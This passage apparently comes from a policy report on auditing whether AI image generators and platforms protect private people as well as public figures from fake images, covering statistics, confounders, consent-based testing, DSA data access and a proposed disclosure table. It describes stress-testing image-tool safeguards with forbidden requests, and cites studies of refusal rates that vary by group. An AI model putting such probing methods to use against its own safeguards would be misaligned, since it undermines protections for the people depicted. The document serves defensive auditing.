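The auditor can also look only at the pairs in which the tool blocked one request and allowed the other. Suppose that out of 460 pairs, the tool blocked only the fake of the public figure in 26 and only the fake of the private person in eight. If the tool treated both groups alike, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. OpenAI used this method, called McNemar's test, to compare ChatGPT Images 2.5 with its predecessor on the same prompts. The new main model let a forbidden image through on 1.09% of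 the test prompts and the old one on 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An auditor who compares many groups will probably find some apparent gaps by chance. With 26 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is about a 74% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), a study of bias in image-recognition software, corrected for this across its 26 main tests.

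### What else could explain a gap?

A tool may treat two people differently for reasons other than fame, such as photo quality. Actors have professional portraits, while most other people have phone pictures. Datta and colleagues took AI-made faces from three collections and sent OpenAI's tool the same requests about each. After five tries, the tool still refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the collection. An auditor who took celebrity photographs from one source and private ones from another could therefore find a gap that large even if fame had no effect. Cropping and compressing every photograph the same way would help.

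Name recognition is harder to account for. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues at Sony's AI research company tested how image models responded to requests for celebrities, fictional characters and logos. The models refused requests for better-known subjects 1.2 times as often as for lesser-known ones, but also produced recognizable pictures of them 1.7 times as often. These figures combine all the categories, so the ratios for celebrities alone may differ. If an auditor enters an unknown teacher's name and gets a picture of a stranger, that isn't evidence of a safeguard, because the model may not know what the teacher looks like.

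The auditor should therefore run two comparisons. In the first, the auditor uploads photographs of both groups without names, to test whether the tool treats the same act differently depending on who is pictured. In the second, the auditor uses the method an abuser would probably use against each person, entering the film star's name but uploading the teacher's photograph, to test how well the tool protects each of them in practice. A tool could treat uploads equally and still protect the film star better because it also has a name filter.

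Recognition can also distort the scoring. Hoag and colleagues' grader worked by recognizing who or what a picture showed, and it was right about only 68% of the images in a separate check. A grader like that would miss many successful fakes of private people, whom it wouldn't recognize, making the tool look better at protecting them than it is. Comparing each result with the uploaded photograph would avoid this problem.

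The private volunteers and public figures also need to match in gender and age. OpenAI's 2025 software for sorting uploaded photographs, which treated people as children in borderline cases, correctly identified only 78% of the adults in its test as adults. If the volunteers look younger than the public figures, a tool with similar software may refuse more requests about the volunteers because of their apparent age.

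Several recent studies have found that refusals vary with the group a request concerns. Khorramrouz and Levy found that three language models more often refused to write abusive text about Jews, Muslims and transgender people than about Taoists or men, although one of the three, GPT-4o, showed no significant difference by gender. Datta and colleagues found that OpenAI's image tool refused requests to make someone look "gay" more often than requests to make someone look "straight". *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models that answer questions about pictures, found that one of them, Qwen2-VL, refused 51% of the time for people in the Asian group and 35% for those in the Black group. But four of the six refused so rarely that there was little to compare.

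A higher refusal rate means better protection when the requests are abusive, but worse service when they are harmless. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) argues that unequal refusal is unjust when a tool is less likely to refuse harmful depictions of vulnerable people.

None of these studies compares public figures with private people, but they show that the auditor should match the two groups by gender and ethnicity. Otherwise, a gap caused by either trait could look like an effect of fame. Labels for these traits are imperfect. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, for example, the race and gender labels came from annotators' impressions or from image prompts, not from how people described themselves. Volunteers can tell the auditor their own gender and ethnicity.

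A filter may also catch an abusive request in English and miss it in Portuguese. The auditor should have native speakers translate whole pairs, so that the requests about the public figure and the private person have the same wording in each language.

### Testing without victims

An audit that made abusive fakes of people without their consent would harm the kind of people it was meant to help. Auditors can instead use synthetic faces to represent private people. Datta and colleagues used AI-made faces for their main analysis. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice changes to famous pictures, replaced some celebrities with synthetic faces. It used software to check that each new face looked different enough from the celebrity it replaced.

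An AI-made face could happen to resemble a real person, so a reverse image search is a sensible extra check. Some AI-made pictures, now including OpenAI's, also contain an invisible watermark. A tool that detects the watermark might treat the face as invented and apply weaker protections.

Synthetic faces can't stand in for public figures, because the test depends on the tool recognizing the person. Photographs of consenting adults are better for testing the protection of both public figures and ordinary people. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok used their own photographs, and an actors' union or a parliament might find well-known volunteers. Finding hundreds would be difficult, so an audit of public figures will probably rely on fewer people and have wider confidence intervals.

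The forbidden requests should not be sexual, even with consent, because any image the tool produced could be leaked. Requests for fake endorsements and fake news scenes are safer, provided the auditor stores the results securely and deletes them afterward. But a tool that does well on fake endorsements may still fail to block sexual fakes, which may go through a different filter. The company should test those itself, with outside experts checking the method and the counts without receiving the images. No outside audit should try to produce sexual images of children, because doing so would be illegal as well as harmful.

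Terms of service are another obstacle. OpenAI's rules for Sora banned using another person's likeness without permission, and the company could penalize users who broke them. Testing with consenting volunteers meets that rule, but an auditor who sends hundreds of requests for fake endorsements still looks like a scammer, and a company may suspend the account partway through the audit. Sending the requests in random order limits the damage, because a suspension will then cut off about as many requests about one group as about the other.

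Companies could promise in writing not to suspend or sue researchers who register their tests in advance, use consenting adults and publish nothing harmful. A company shouldn't know which accounts the researchers are using, because it could apply stricter filters to those accounts. An independent body could keep the list of test accounts and confirm afterwards that an account belonged to a registered researcher.

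### Comparing response times to reports

To test a platform, the auditor posts matched fakes of consenting people, reports each one and records when the platform removes it. The accounts should have almost no followers, and the auditor should delete anything the platform leaves up, so that the fakes mislead as few people as possible. The low follower counts make the test less realistic, because platforms often prioritize posts that are spreading.

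An average removal time can be very misleading if the platform never removes some of the posts. Suppose an auditor reports 100 fakes of public figures and 100 of private people. The platform removes all the fakes of public figures after 30 hours. It removes 60 of the fakes of private people after ten hours and leaves the other 40 up. Judged by average removal time, the platform seems three times as fast for private people, but after 48 hours 40% of the fakes of private people are still online and none of those of public figures are. The auditor should therefore publish the share still online after one day, two days and a week. In Li and colleagues' 2024 test of X, the platform removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, so there was no average to calculate.

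The way people report matters too. If every volunteer uses the public form, the test shows only whether the form works equally well for both groups. But a film star's main advantage may be that her agent can email a contact at the company. To measure this, some of the public figures could report through their usual contacts, and the auditor could compare the two routes.

### Getting data from companies

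Even a well-designed test can't show how many people attempt abuse or how platforms handle real reports. Researchers used to get some data directly from platforms, but X ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now offers outsiders the strongest legal route to measuring this. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the law requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks, including gender-based violence and harm to minors, to undergo independent audits and to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study these risks and judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. For a sample of intimate fakes, they could ask how long each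 took to be removed after it was reported and whether the person shown was a public figure. Article 40(12) lets other researchers, including those at non-profits, use publicly accessible data on the service.

The Digital Services Act's extra duties will apply to part of ChatGPT by January 2027, because the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, but they think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. It's unclear whether image generation would count too. Either way, Article 40(12) would probably reveal little about fakes made in ChatGPT,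 because private chats aren't publicly accessible.

Companies can also interpret their duties narrowly. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that Article 40 of the DSA never defines "data", and argues that this lets platforms limit the term to predefined, aggregated figures. Researchers couldn't use such figures to compare protection if the company had never split them by who was shown. Records of intimate abuse are extremely sensitive, so there is good reason for caution, but researchers can study delays using times and group labels, without names or pictures.

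X was slow to open itself to outside scrutiny. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). In Canada, the privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had used personal information for sexualized deepfakes without valid consent. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that both companies then promised quarterly reports and annual independent audits, and that the commissioner reserved judgment on how effective these would be. The audits would be a good opportunity to compare how well famous and private people are protected, if the commissioner asked for that.

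Anyone can read the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires companies to publish. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free library that lets people search these documents with an AI assistant. Searching it is a quick way to check whether a company reports results by group. A company can still leave out an inconvenient subject, as X did when it omitted Grok from three annual reports.

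### What companies should publish

Companies could answer most of these questions by publishing one short table and updating it every few months. The Oversight Board made a similar but narrower request in 2021, when it asked for cross-check's error rates.

The table should have separate results for public figures, private adults, children, and people the company can't classify. Each result needs the number of cases behind it and a 95% interval. The company can produce these results without identifying anyone. Trained reviewers can label a random sample of requests and posts. The sample should include some that no filter flagged and no user reported, because otherwise the company would count only the abuse it already knew about. An outside auditor should check the labels.

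| Figure for each group | How to count it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Forbidden requests and posted fakes, estimated from the random sample | Shows whom abusers target and how often |
| Recall | Forbidden items blocked ÷ all forbidden items | Shows how much abuse gets through |
| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests | Shows what the protection costs honest users |
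| Time to removal | Median hours from posting and from the first report, and the share still up after 48 hours | Separates slow discovery from slow enforcement |
| Repeat appearance | Share of removed fakes that return within 30 days, including altered copies | Shows whether victims have to keep reporting |
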